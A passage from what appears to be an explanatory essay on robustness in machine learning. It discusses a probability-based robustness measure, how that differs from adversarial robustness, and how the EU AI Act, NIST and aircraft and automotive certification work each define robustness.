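*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₁.

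A message that scores 0.8 in the spam filter is about five times as likely to be spam as legitimate mail, so *r* is 0.80. The filter's verdict would be wrong only if those odds were off by a factor of five or more. For a message that scores 0.1, *r* is 0.18, and an error of about 22% in the odds would be enough to make the verdict wrong.

To test the measure, Lassance and De Bock ranked predictions by *r* and discarded the least robust first. Accuracy on the remaining predictions improved for several types of model. An operator could use *r* to send doubtful messages to a person, or to choose between two models for each input.

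The measure does not show whether a prediction would withstand an attack, and Lassance and De Bock distinguish it from adversarial robustness. They vary the model's probabilities, while an attacker varies the input. A spammer who edits a message until it scores −0.8 gets a wrong verdict with an *r* of 0.80, the same as the correct verdict on a message at +0.8. Biggio and Roli recommend testing with this kind of attack, which aims for a confident mistake instead of the smallest change that causes any mistake.

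### Third property, protection or reliability

Researchers may agree on how to measure robustness but disagree about what kind of property it is. Ramirez and colleagues list it alongside integrity and availability. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a separate quality of a trustworthy model, along with privacy and fairness, and measure it by the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly.

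Xiong and colleagues define robustness as a system's "resilience to malicious attacks", which protects its integrity, availability and confidentiality. This definition is close to how Barreno and colleagues use the word, and it does not make robustness a separate property alongside those three.

Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars often use the word "robustness" with no attacker in mind. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper whose stated scope excludes cybersecurity, names robustness as one of seven main challenges and groups it with reliability.

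Laws and standards are divided as well. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate properties, and will require high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of each. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and poisoned data and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. NIST has used "robustness" in both senses. In its taxonomy of attacks, the word means the ability to withstand attacks. In its AI Risk Management Framework, it means the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, a broader definition taken from an ISO/IEC specification. The framework places robustness under validity and reliability, apart from security.

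The choice of definition affects who has to test what. Suppose a car's camera misreads one stop sign because of snow and another because someone has put stickers on it. Ben Braiek and Khomh would count both as failures of robustness. Under Article 15, the snow falls mainly under robustness and the stickers under cybersecurity, so different teams may be responsible for them. Delseny and colleagues cover only the snow. A supplier that promises a "robust" model could be using the word in any of these senses.

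Neither test can replace the other. A proof that covers every change within a radius also covers natural changes of that size, but heavy snow alters an image far more than the usual radius allows. A good average score on snowy images is weak evidence of how a model will handle stickers designed to cause a mistake.

The best argument for Xiong and colleagues' view is that a single robustness score may not show which protection failed. If an attacker makes a smoothed classifier abstain on half its inputs, the classifier keeps its integrity, in the sense that it gives no wrong answers, but loses much of its availability. Certified accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, although a self-driving car and a spam filter should respond to them very differently.

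Whether robustness needs to be listed as a separate property depends mostly on what "integrity" means. Under the error account, an edited spam message that gets through is already a loss of integrity, so listing robustness separately on a scorecard would count the same failure twice. It is not a loss of integrity under the protection account, so people who use the word in that sense need another term for the failure, and "robustness" is the obvious one.
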